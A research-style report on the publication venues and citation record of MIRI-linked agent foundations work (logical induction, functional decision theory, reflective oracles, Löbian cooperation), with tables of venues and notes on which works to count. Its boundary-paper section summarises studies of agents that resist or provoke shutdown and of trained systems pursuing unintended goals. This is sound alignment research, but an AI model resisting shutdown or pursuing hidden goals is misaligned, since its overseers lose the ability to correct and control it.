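# The Peer-Reviewed Publication and Citation Record of Agent Foundations Research

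## What agent foundations research is and how academic publication works

Agent foundations research uses mathematics and philosophy to study how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about would ideally reason, make decisions and pursue goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and the motivating case is a future AI system more capable than people. Textbook theories of learning and rational choice mostly place the agent outside its environment and give it unlimited time to think. A real machine is part of its environment, has limited hardware, shares the world with other machines that may predict what it will do, and may end up designing its own successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided the core of the problem into four topics: how an agent can model a world that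 contains it, how it should choose, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, and how it can reason reliably about an agent smarter than itself. They compared the problem to chess, where no program can search the whole tree of possible moves, but where confidence in a practical program would have been hard to justify before Claude Shannon described the ideal solution in terms of trees and search in 1950. They also deliberately picked "uncrowded" problems, which few others were working on. This affects citation counts, because a paper on such a problem starts with few potential citers.

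Most of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under its former name, the Singularity Institute, it had split its effort between research, rationality training and an annual conference. In early 2013 it decided to concentrate on mathematics. One of the reasons MIRI (2013) gave was academic "traction". It argued that a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a clearly stated problem, and may work on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. It cited the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had commented on a draft within hours of its being posted on MIRI's blog. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the shift produced about as much public-facing research of this kind in one year as in all earlier years combined. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) records that people with students then wanted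 to know what those students could work on. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda answered that question.

MIRI later lost confidence in the approach. It began to scale back its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in late 2020, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of that June. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, now doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. By December, MIRI (2024) was describing alignment research everywhere as having gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", a criticism of its pace rather than the quality of its theorems. The research continued elsewhere with less funding. Abram Demski, a member of the team, opened a Patreon account and asked for donations in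 *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Iliad announced a third Agent Foundations conference, for about 35 people, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, and ILIAD's organisers planned for more than 100 at a broader meeting on the mathematics of alignment that August. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invited mathematicians new to the subject to work on its open problems.

### Four results

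Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved, and for improving those probabilities with more thinking time. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must already be just as sure of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one based on a market. Each statement becomes a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on a given day serves as the statement's probability. Roughly, the new requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits.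 The paper gives an algorithm that meets this requirement and proves that any algorithm meeting it behaves well in several ways. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm is wasteful and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

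Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, recommends defecting, because nothing done in one room affects the other. An FDT agent cooperates because it recognizes that its twin is using the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion. Evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news, also gets the twins to cooperate. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it goes wrong in an imaginary world where one lesion causes both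 a love of smoking and cancer, because the evidential agent gives up smoking even though smoking is harmless there. Defenders of causal decision theory standardly reply that puzzles about predictors simply reward irrational people. FDT is therefore a position in a philosophical dispute that no proof will settle.

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle themselves. It removes a problem that appears in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, neither "heads" nor "tails" is a consistent choice for either of them. The oracle in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability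 above or below p. When the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program asks what it will output and then does the opposite, because the oracle can give each answer half the time and the program then outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose with the oracle's help play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. More recently, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the idea to finding strategies for players whose beliefs give some probability to what the other players actually do, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle for agents that are part of the world they predict.

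Löbian cooperation is cooperation between programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will. Earlier authors had programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so changing a single character prevented cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that both find one. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs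 and cooperate, and the system can verify this from the code. So the statement has a proof, and they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had already shown this in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues credit, so the best-known step of the result predates its publication record. More recently, as Levine reports, Duclaux and colleagues formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

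### How research gets published

Peer review is how a journal or conference checks a paper before accepting it. An editor or programme committee sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same area, usually unpaid and anonymous, who report on whether it is correct, new and worth readers' time. The editor or committee then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Reviewers rarely verify every line of a long proof, and wrong papers do get through. A theorem can also be true without having been reviewed. A proof checked in Lean is better evidence of correctness than a referee's report, but it doesn't show whether the result matters to the field, and referees give an opinion on that. For a proposal like FDT, referees also have to judge whether the argument is persuasive, and two competent philosophers may well disagree.

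Research papers are released in several forms, and some are checked much more than others. The examples below all come from the publication list on MIRI's website.

| Form | Who checks it first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Only the organisation that issues it | "Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty" (MIRI, 2015) |
| Preprint | Moderators of a public archive such as arXiv, who screen for topic and basic form | "Embedded Agency" (2019) |
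| Workshop paper | A few reviewers at a smaller meeting, usually with a lower bar | "Quantilizers" (AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, 2016) |
| Proceedings paper | Several reviewers and a programme committee, to a fixed deadline | "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016) |
| Journal article | An editor and referees, often over several rounds of revision | "Cheating Death in Damascus" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) |

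Peer-reviewed papers in journals and in the permanent proceedings of conferences are called archival papers. They form the lasting record that other researchers expect to find and cite. Workshops often keep no such record, partly so that authors can later submit an improved version elsewhere. Publication lists do not always show which kind of paper an entry is. MIRI's list, for example, uses the phrase "paper presented at" for both workshop papers and main conference papers.

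The same work can also appear in several forms. Soares's "The Value Learning Problem" started as a technical report, went to a workshop and became a chapter in a 2018 book. Editors of such books vary a lot in how strictly they review, and a chapter is not an archival paper in the sense above. Andrew Critch's "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents" (2016) presents a version of Löbian cooperation for programs that search only proofs of limited length. Critch posted it as a preprint, and *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it three years later under a different title, so anyone checking in 2017 would have classified it as unreviewed.

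The form of publication that counts most depends on the discipline. Computer scientists treat their leading conferences as main venues because results date quickly and a conference typically decides within months, while a journal may take a year or more. The most selective conferences reject most submissions, so hiring committees give a paper there the weight that other fields give a journal article. Philosophers mostly use conferences to present work and hear objections, then publish in journals. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Ben Levinstein, was presented at a formal epistemology workshop before the journal published it. Logicians also rely on journals, partly because a referee may need months to check a long proof. Agent foundations spans all these disciplines, so a complete count of its publications must include both AI conference papers and philosophy journal articles.

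### Citations and who makes them

A citation index is a database that records which works cite which. Its software collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a record of the cited work and counts the matches. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Scopus all work this way, but their totals differ because they cover different sets of documents. Matching is least reliable for work that exists in several versions. MIRI's list has separate entries, with different titles, for the preprint and the workshop paper on Löbian cooperation, whereas *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both in a single reference. An index that keeps two records will split the citations between them. The 2022 paper also cites a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in this area discuss their work. The indexes miss most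 citations from forum posts to papers because they concentrate on scholarly documents.

A raw total also combines citations from people with very different relations to the work. A self-citation comes from a work that shares at least one author with the cited work. A community citation comes from someone other than the authors who works for, or receives funding from, an AI safety organisation. All other citations are outside citations. *Logical Induction* contains examples of the first two. It cites earlier papers by Garrabrant, which are self-citations, and a MIRI technical report by Paul Christiano, who is not among its authors. The Christiano citation is a community citation because all five authors gave MIRI as their affiliation. Levine's survey on AI safety, which cites both logical induction and Löbian cooperation, is harder to classify. Its classification depends on who employed and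 funded Levine rather than on the survey's subject, and that information isn't in a citation index.

Self-citations and community citations are legitimate. People who work on problems that few others study have to cite themselves and their colleagues. But a few dozen researchers who read each other's papers can build up respectable citation totals without any readers elsewhere, so a total alone doesn't show that anyone outside the group has read the work.

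MIRI moved to mathematics in 2013 partly because it expected academics to pick mathematics up more readily than speculation about the future of AI. One can check whether they did by looking at which works passed peer review and at what sort of venue, who cites them besides the authors and their colleagues in AI safety, and whether those outside researchers use the results or only mention them. It is harder to judge how much this can show about the influence of research that often circulated entirely outside journals and conferences.

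## Choosing which works to count

MIRI's publications page is the natural place to start, since MIRI issued most of the early work, but the page lists everything MIRI put its name to. The headings for 2013 to 2021 hold 80 entries, including a survey asking researchers when AI will outperform people, a case study of Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons, an article on embryo selection, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI and an agenda for research on machine learning. The page has no entries for 2022 or 2023. The seven entries for 2024 and 2025 all concern governance and AI policy, such as how to verify an international agreement on AI development. A citation total for the whole page therefore covers all of MIRI's work, and agent foundations accounts for only part of it.

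### The core list

An entry belongs on the core list if its main subject is logical uncertainty, decision theory, self-reference, embedded agents or program cooperation. Self-reference mostly means the problem of an AI system that designs a smarter successor. Ideally, the system could conclude that the successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons much as it does and its own reasoning is sound. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this sort of argument makes a formal system inconsistent, and MIRI looked for a way around that in many of its early reports.

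This rule is narrower than MIRI's own use of the name because its five subjects cover only what is distinctive about agent foundations. It leaves out the last two of the six topics in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, value specification and agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, because both also run through MIRI's second agenda. That agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), describes "highly reliable agent design" as a separate research programme on which the first agenda puts significant focus. An outside review, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), likewise puts decision theory and logical uncertainty under reliability, and gives value specification and the correction of faulty agents separate headings.

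The rule admits 45 of the 80 entries. In the table, each core entry's type is the most formal version that MIRI records.

| MIRI's heading | All entries | Core list | Core: journal or conference | Core: workshop or book chapter | Core: preprint | Core: report, draft or note | Boundary works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2014 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
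| 2015 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2016 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020–21 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 45 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 23 | 7 |

Two-thirds of the core list dates from 2013 to 2015, and about half of the list consists of reports, drafts and notes. Each work counts under the year it was first released, so "Cheating Death in Damascus" counts under 2017 even though its journal printed it in 2020. One of the 11 journal and conference papers, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is still labeled "forthcoming". The list starts in 2013, so it leaves out a few earlier papers that would qualify by subject, notably Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" (2010).

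Some of these decisions could go the other way. The core list includes the agenda and the annotated bibliography that shares its original title, although both also cover values and error tolerance. It also includes Kosoy's "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models" and Garrabrant's "Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets", which are relevant to embedded agents but could be classed as learning theory and causal inference. It leaves out two papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward), one on why agents with different goals would all seek resources, and a short note on priors over preferences. Depending on how strict the compiler is, the list might have between 41 and 49 entries.

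Some works also have more than one entry. Logical induction has three, for the full paper, an abridged report and a conference paper by the same five authors. Löbian cooperation in its original form has two. Merging these leaves 42 works. Titles and even author order change between versions, and MIRI says its *Revisions* page, which tracks such changes, is incomplete.

A ready-made index doesn't settle which works to count. As of its April 2024 update, the computer science bibliography dblp had 12 records for Nate Soares, whereas MIRI's page has 21 entries under his name. dblp omits the technical reports and the philosophy article, and it lists "Logical Induction" twice because the paper is in two archives.

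### Seven works on the boundary

Among the 35 entries that fail the rule are seven that another compiler could reasonably include.

By MIRI's own usage, *Corrigibility* (2015) has the best claim to inclusion. In it, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study how to design an agent that lets its programmers switch it off. In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that if the fixed utility is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Setting it equal to the most utility the agent could otherwise get removes both incentives in this simple case.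 But they know of no utility function that meets all five of their requirements, one of which is that any agents the original agent builds must obey shutdown commands too. They use the same method as the core papers, proving theorems about ideal agents, but their subject is how to make an agent accept correction, which an agent could refuse even if it reasoned perfectly. Including the paper would also mean including its successors, such as Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) and a workshop paper by Nayebi (2026) that restates the five requirements.

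*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) has a weaker claim to a place on the core list. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It often rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot learns to stay indoors. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, avoids this bias in the long run, because it learns the value of the best next action even when an interruption forces a different one. Another algorithm, Sarsa, needs a small change. A later part of the paper extends the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. That part would suit the core list, but the rest is reinforcement learning, and MIRI filed the work under "error-tolerant agent designs" in its announcement, *New paper* (2016). Orseau worked at Google DeepMind and Armstrong at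 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with MIRI as a second affiliation. The Oxford institute lists both this paper and "Corrigibility" among its publications, so a comparison of institutes could easily count them twice.

"Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (Carey, 2017) and "Corrigibility" should be counted or left out together, because MIRI funded Carey's work and he tests his systems against the "Corrigibility" requirements. Earlier researchers had shown that a system unsure of what people want has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence about their wishes. Carey shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In his example, one system in ten has a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, or 5% of all games, the system ignores the order and loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No game can earn more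 than 2 points, so the person giving the orders loses on average whatever they do. Forcing the system to obey shutdown orders raises the best achievable average to 0.9, at least until the system finds a way to avoid the states in which anyone can give the order.

"Quantilizers" is the closest call. A quantilizer takes a list of possible actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take each one, and picks at random from the top 10% (or some other share) by expected utility. With a 10% share, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the original weights, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of following those weights. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) presents this as an alternative to maximising expected utility, and a mathematical rule for choosing between actions resembles decision theory. The paper is not on the core list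 because Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers to limit the damage when programmers give an agent the wrong utility function. The second agenda covers the same idea under the name "mild optimization". FDT, by contrast, is an account of how an agent should choose even if its utility function is right.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a limit on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and reasoning. Someone who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst means to it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since some of the simplest are absurd, including the explanation that the person has no preferences and just happens to act this way. The theorem is as abstract as anything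 on the core list, but it concerns the specification of values, and the research took place at Oxford.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, sorts the ways a measure stops working once people or machines aim at it. It could be included because "Embedded Agency", which Garrabrant co-wrote, uses the same categories. However, the categories apply equally to school exams and sales targets, and the paper has no theory of an ideal agent.

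"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and four others including Garrabrant, discusses the possibility that training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. This resembles the core problem of an agent that builds another agent. But the paper is about machine learning, and researchers mostly read it as a warning about trained neural networks.

Adding seven boundary papers to a list of 45 could determine the citation total. Suppose the 45 core entries averaged 20 citations each, or 900 altogether. A single boundary paper with 900 citations would double the total, and a reader could not tell from it that interest in logic and decision theory had not changed. These numbers are invented, but boundary works are the most likely to be cited that heavily, because they are written for people in machine learning, who far outnumber those who study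 Löb's theorem. The median is much safer to use, because adding seven papers moves it by at most four places in the ranking, however many citations they have.

### What one institute's page misses

MIRI's page leaves out other people's research on the same problems, so the core list understates the field's output even for the years it covers. The review by Everitt and colleagues cites papers from 2012 and 2015 by researchers outside MIRI on decision theory and on agents embedded in space and time. Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2019.

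MIRI's page also omits at least two papers by its own staff. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) lists Carnegie Mellon as the affiliation of two authors and MIRI as that of the third. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) lists MIRI as an affiliation for four of its six authors.

A second list, current to 5 December 2026, covers the years from 2022 on. It uses the same five subjects, but a paper from outside MIRI must also build on the line of research that the core list covers. Without that condition, "decision theory" would take in every philosophy article on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take a second box when a good predictor has already filled the first according to its forecast of your choice. Sixteen works qualify, with two each from 2022 and 2023 and four each from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

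Five of the works are about program cooperation. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) collected open problems, including matchups between programs whose outcomes nobody has proved. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* came out the same year, followed by *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) and *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses DupocBot, which works much like FairBot, as its standard example. When both players use DupocBot, neither can gain by switching to another program.

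Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's paper extends logical induction from beliefs to choices. Their agent can take a guaranteed 0.6, or a bet that pays 1 if a very remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which it can't do. Their theory treats each efficiently computable strategy as a hypothesis with a promised reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis whose promised reward is higher than the agent expects to get, and must follow those that deliver the promised reward. Over a long series of such bets, it learns to take the 0.6. The only entry on decision theory in the narrower sense is *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which analyses FDT as a combination of two separate ideas: choosing a policy before seeing the evidence, and an unusual notion of causation.

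Three more papers concern agents that are part of their world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines AIXI, an ideal learning agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. The obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, and the paper identifies where it does and doesn't. The other two are the 2025 papers on reflective oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

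*Factored space models* continues Garrabrant's 2021 paper on finite factored sets. It replaces the usual causal graph with a structure that can also represent variables fixed entirely by other variables, such as the average of several numbers. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) develops the mathematics further. Both are on the second list because the 2021 paper is on the first, so a compiler who rejects that paper should drop all three.

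The last four papers belong to infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel began. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it, so an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions and chooses whatever does best in the worst case. The papers are *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026). Their motive is clearly agent foundations, but their theorems are ordinary learning theory. Leaving them out would reduce the second list to 12.

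At least three of the 16 works are journal or conference papers: the one on bounded inductive rationality and two of Kosoy's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also went through conference review. Most of the others are so far known only as preprints.

Four recent papers came close to being included. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses FDT as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. It remarks that if one-boxers' greater winnings in its version of Newcomb's problem count against causal decision theory, they count equally against FDT. That makes it more a citing work than a continuation. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies probabilities for logical statements in a tradition that goes back to Rudolf Carnap, long before MIRI. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) has five references to Kosoy, two of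 them to versions of the same paper, but could be classed as ordinary learning theory. *Natural Latents* (2025) examines when two agents with different concepts can translate between them. It has the strongest case of the four, because Soares and Fallenstein's agenda included the similar problem of finding, in an agent's model of the world, the things its goals refer to. Including all four would bring the second list to 20.

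The search behind the second list relied mostly on arXiv, where computer scientists post nearly everything and philosophers post much less, so the list is most likely to be missing philosophy articles. Upload dates can also be misleading. Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* was uploaded in 2023, but it is a MIRI working paper from 2013 and is already on the core list.

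## Which results appeared in reviewed conferences and journals

All 11 journal and conference papers on the core list are now in print. Only one needed checking, because MIRI and the publisher, College Publications, still list Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's paper on estimating the answers to hard problems as forthcoming. But dblp's page for *IfCoLog Journal of Logics and their Applications, Volume 7* lists it in the August 2020 issue.

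| Year | Paper | Venue and pages | Review | What the reviewed version contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), pp. 21–32 | Conference | Two problems for agents that reason about their own successors |
| 2015 | "Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" | AGI, pp. 60–69 | Conference | Ideal reasoners that can model themselves |
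| 2015 | "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings" | AGI, pp. 156–165 | Conference | Shortened version of a preprint on decision theory |
| 2015 | "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) | Conference | A method for trusting proofs about proofs, with working code |
| 2015 | "Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence" | Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI), pp. 411–415 | Conference | Shortened version of the preprint on reflective oracles |
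| 2016 | "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) | Conference | Solution to a problem in game theory, using reflective oracles |
| 2016 | "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" | AGI | Conference | A forerunner of logical induction |
| 2017 | "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience" | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), pp. 221–235 | Conference, from an extended abstract | Shortened version of "Logical Induction" |
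| 2019 | "A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem" | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, pp. 1368–1381 | Journal | Löbian cooperation for programs with limited resources |
| 2020 | "Cheating Death in Damascus" | *The Journal of Philosophy*, pp. 237–266 | Journal | The case for FDT against its two main rivals |
| 2020 | "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" | *IfCoLog Journal of Logics and their Applications*, pp. 561–675 | Journal | A theory of probability for reasoners with limited time |

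The eight conference papers came out between 2014 and 2017, and the three journal articles in 2019 and 2020. Benja Fallenstein co-wrote six of the 11 papers and Nate Soares five. Seven of the eight conference papers have at least one of them as an author. Three of the 11 papers are about reflective oracles: the ones at LORI and UAI, and "Reflective Variants" at AGI.

### The AGI conference

Half of the conference papers appeared at AGI. In the 2015 *Call for Papers*, the organisers described their subject as "the original goal of the AI field", meaning machines with general intelligence at or possibly beyond the human level. A paper about an AI system that designs its own successor needed no special justification there. But AGI is a small specialist meeting, and its papers mostly reached people who already took such machines seriously.

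The AGI conference rejected about half of its submissions. Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider's *Artificial General Intelligence 7th International Conference, AGI 2014* (2014) contains 22 papers and 8 posters from 65 submissions, an acceptance rate of 46%, or 34% for the papers alone. The next year's volume, Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov's *Artificial General Intelligence 8th International Conference, AGI 2015* (2015), contains 41 papers from 72 submissions, or 57%, but 18 of the 41 were posters. The other 23, or 32% of submissions, were talks, and they included both of MIRI's core papers, according to dblp's *8. AGI 2015*.

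In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares built on Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model of agents embedded in space and time. Orseau was also one of the volume's three editors. Suppose such an agent can rewrite itself and treats its future versions as part of its surroundings. If it trusts their reasoning as fully as its own, it can put off an important task forever, because on any given day it can prove that a later version will do it. If it doesn't trust them, it can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares showed both problems in one formal model and offered only partial solutions.

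"Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" is about two ideal reasoners that no computer could run. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter ones. AIXI uses predictions of this kind to choose actions. The original AIXI must be larger than its environment, so it can't consider that the environment might contain a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor gave both reasoners a reflective oracle, which lets AIXI form hypotheses about itself and copies of itself without paradox, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained when announcing a later paper.

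Scott Garrabrant and five co-authors wrote the 2016 paper, which proposes a test for methods of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In the test, each statement says that the first digit of a number is 1, and the numbers come from an endless sequence of numbers too large for anyone to compute. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, suggests that about 30.1% of these statements are true. A reasoner that can't calculate the digits should therefore settle on a probability of 30.1%. Garrabrant and his co-authors gave an algorithm that passes the test. Logical induction, which came out the same year, passes this kind of test and has many other good properties, so it largely replaced the earlier algorithm.

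### ITP and UAI

ITP is the main conference for people who write proofs that a computer can check. The 2015 meeting accepted 27 of 54 submissions. Besides MIRI's paper, dblp's *6. ITP 2015* lists a formalisation of the theory of error-correcting codes and a paper on robots that run on constructive real numbers. ITP's acceptance rate was slightly higher than AGI 2014's, but acceptance rates are a poor way to compare conferences across fields. Few people submit to a theorem-proving conference without a working system, which keeps the weakest papers out of the submission count.

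Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper concerns the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to trusting a successor's reasoning. They got around it in HOL4, a widely used proof checker, by assuming that a "large cardinal" exists, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove there is one. This let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and carry conclusions from the inner version to the outer one. With an endless series of such assumptions, the method extends to systems that replace their own code. The paper is the only one of the 11 whose main product is software, and outside experts later assessed it again for one of MIRI's funders.

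UAI is a mainstream AI research conference. Its parent association, AUAI, calls it "one of the premier international conferences" on representing knowledge, learning and reasoning under uncertainty. ML Anthology lists 100 papers for UAI 2016, where Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented their work on the grain of truth problem. That count indicates the size of the conference, but not how many submissions were rejected.

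The problem they solved goes back to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. Game theorists can describe players who eventually do well in a repeated game, as long as each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the game it is really playing. That probability is called the "grain of truth", and it is hard to guarantee. Suppose a player makes a long list of strategies its opponent might use. The opponent's best strategy against that player is usually missing from the list. Adding it changes the player's own behaviour, which creates a new best strategy for the opponent that is also missing.

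Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that avoids this. The class contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, as well as the best strategies for players whose beliefs cover the whole class. They also proved that a program can approximate the oracle as closely as desired, given enough time.

They also showed that in an unknown environment, a player who always does what its beliefs recommend may never learn to play optimally. Players do better with Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. The players' strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium. This result relies on a separate paper about Thompson sampling by Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Marcus Hutter, which UAI accepted the same year.

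"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, is probably the strongest conference publication on the core list. It answers a question that game theorists had asked 23 years earlier, so reviewers could judge the answer without first accepting MIRI's view of which problems matter.

### Conference papers that shorten longer work

Three of the eight conference papers contain only part of a longer work: the LORI paper on reflective oracles, the TARK paper on logical induction, and "Two Attempts" at AGI 2015. For the first two, reviewers approved much less than the complete version, so saying that reflective oracles or logical induction "passed peer review" could easily mislead readers.

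Fallenstein and colleagues presented reflective oracles at LORI in a five-page paper. The *LORI-V* call for papers on the Logic List invited work from any area of logic that bears on rationality and interaction. It allowed 12 pages plus one for references, so the page limit doesn't explain why the printed paper is so short. According to the call, the organisers also planned to invite full versions of selected papers for a journal special issue. MIRI's publication list has no such version of this paper, and the full argument is still available only as a preprint.

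Springer calls the 2015 LORI meeting a workshop in its description of the proceedings, *Logic, Rationality, and Interaction*, but the organisers called it a conference. Anyone who sorts papers by the word "workshop" might leave the LORI paper out of the archival column and report 10 papers instead of 11. The paper belongs with the conference papers because it appeared in a 39-paper volume that is a permanent record in a standard series.

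TARK is a conference on reasoning about knowledge and rationality that met every two years. It lists AI, cryptography, distributed computing, economics, linguistics, philosophy and psychology among the fields it brings together. The first two papers in dblp's *16th TARK 2017* are about a puzzle called "Cheryl's Birthday" and a logic of gossip. Logical induction suited this audience because people in these fields had been trying for decades to describe reasoners who don't know every consequence of what they know, a problem they call logical omniscience. The title of the conference paper by Garrabrant and his four co-authors includes the phrase "logical non-omniscience" and doesn't mention logical induction.

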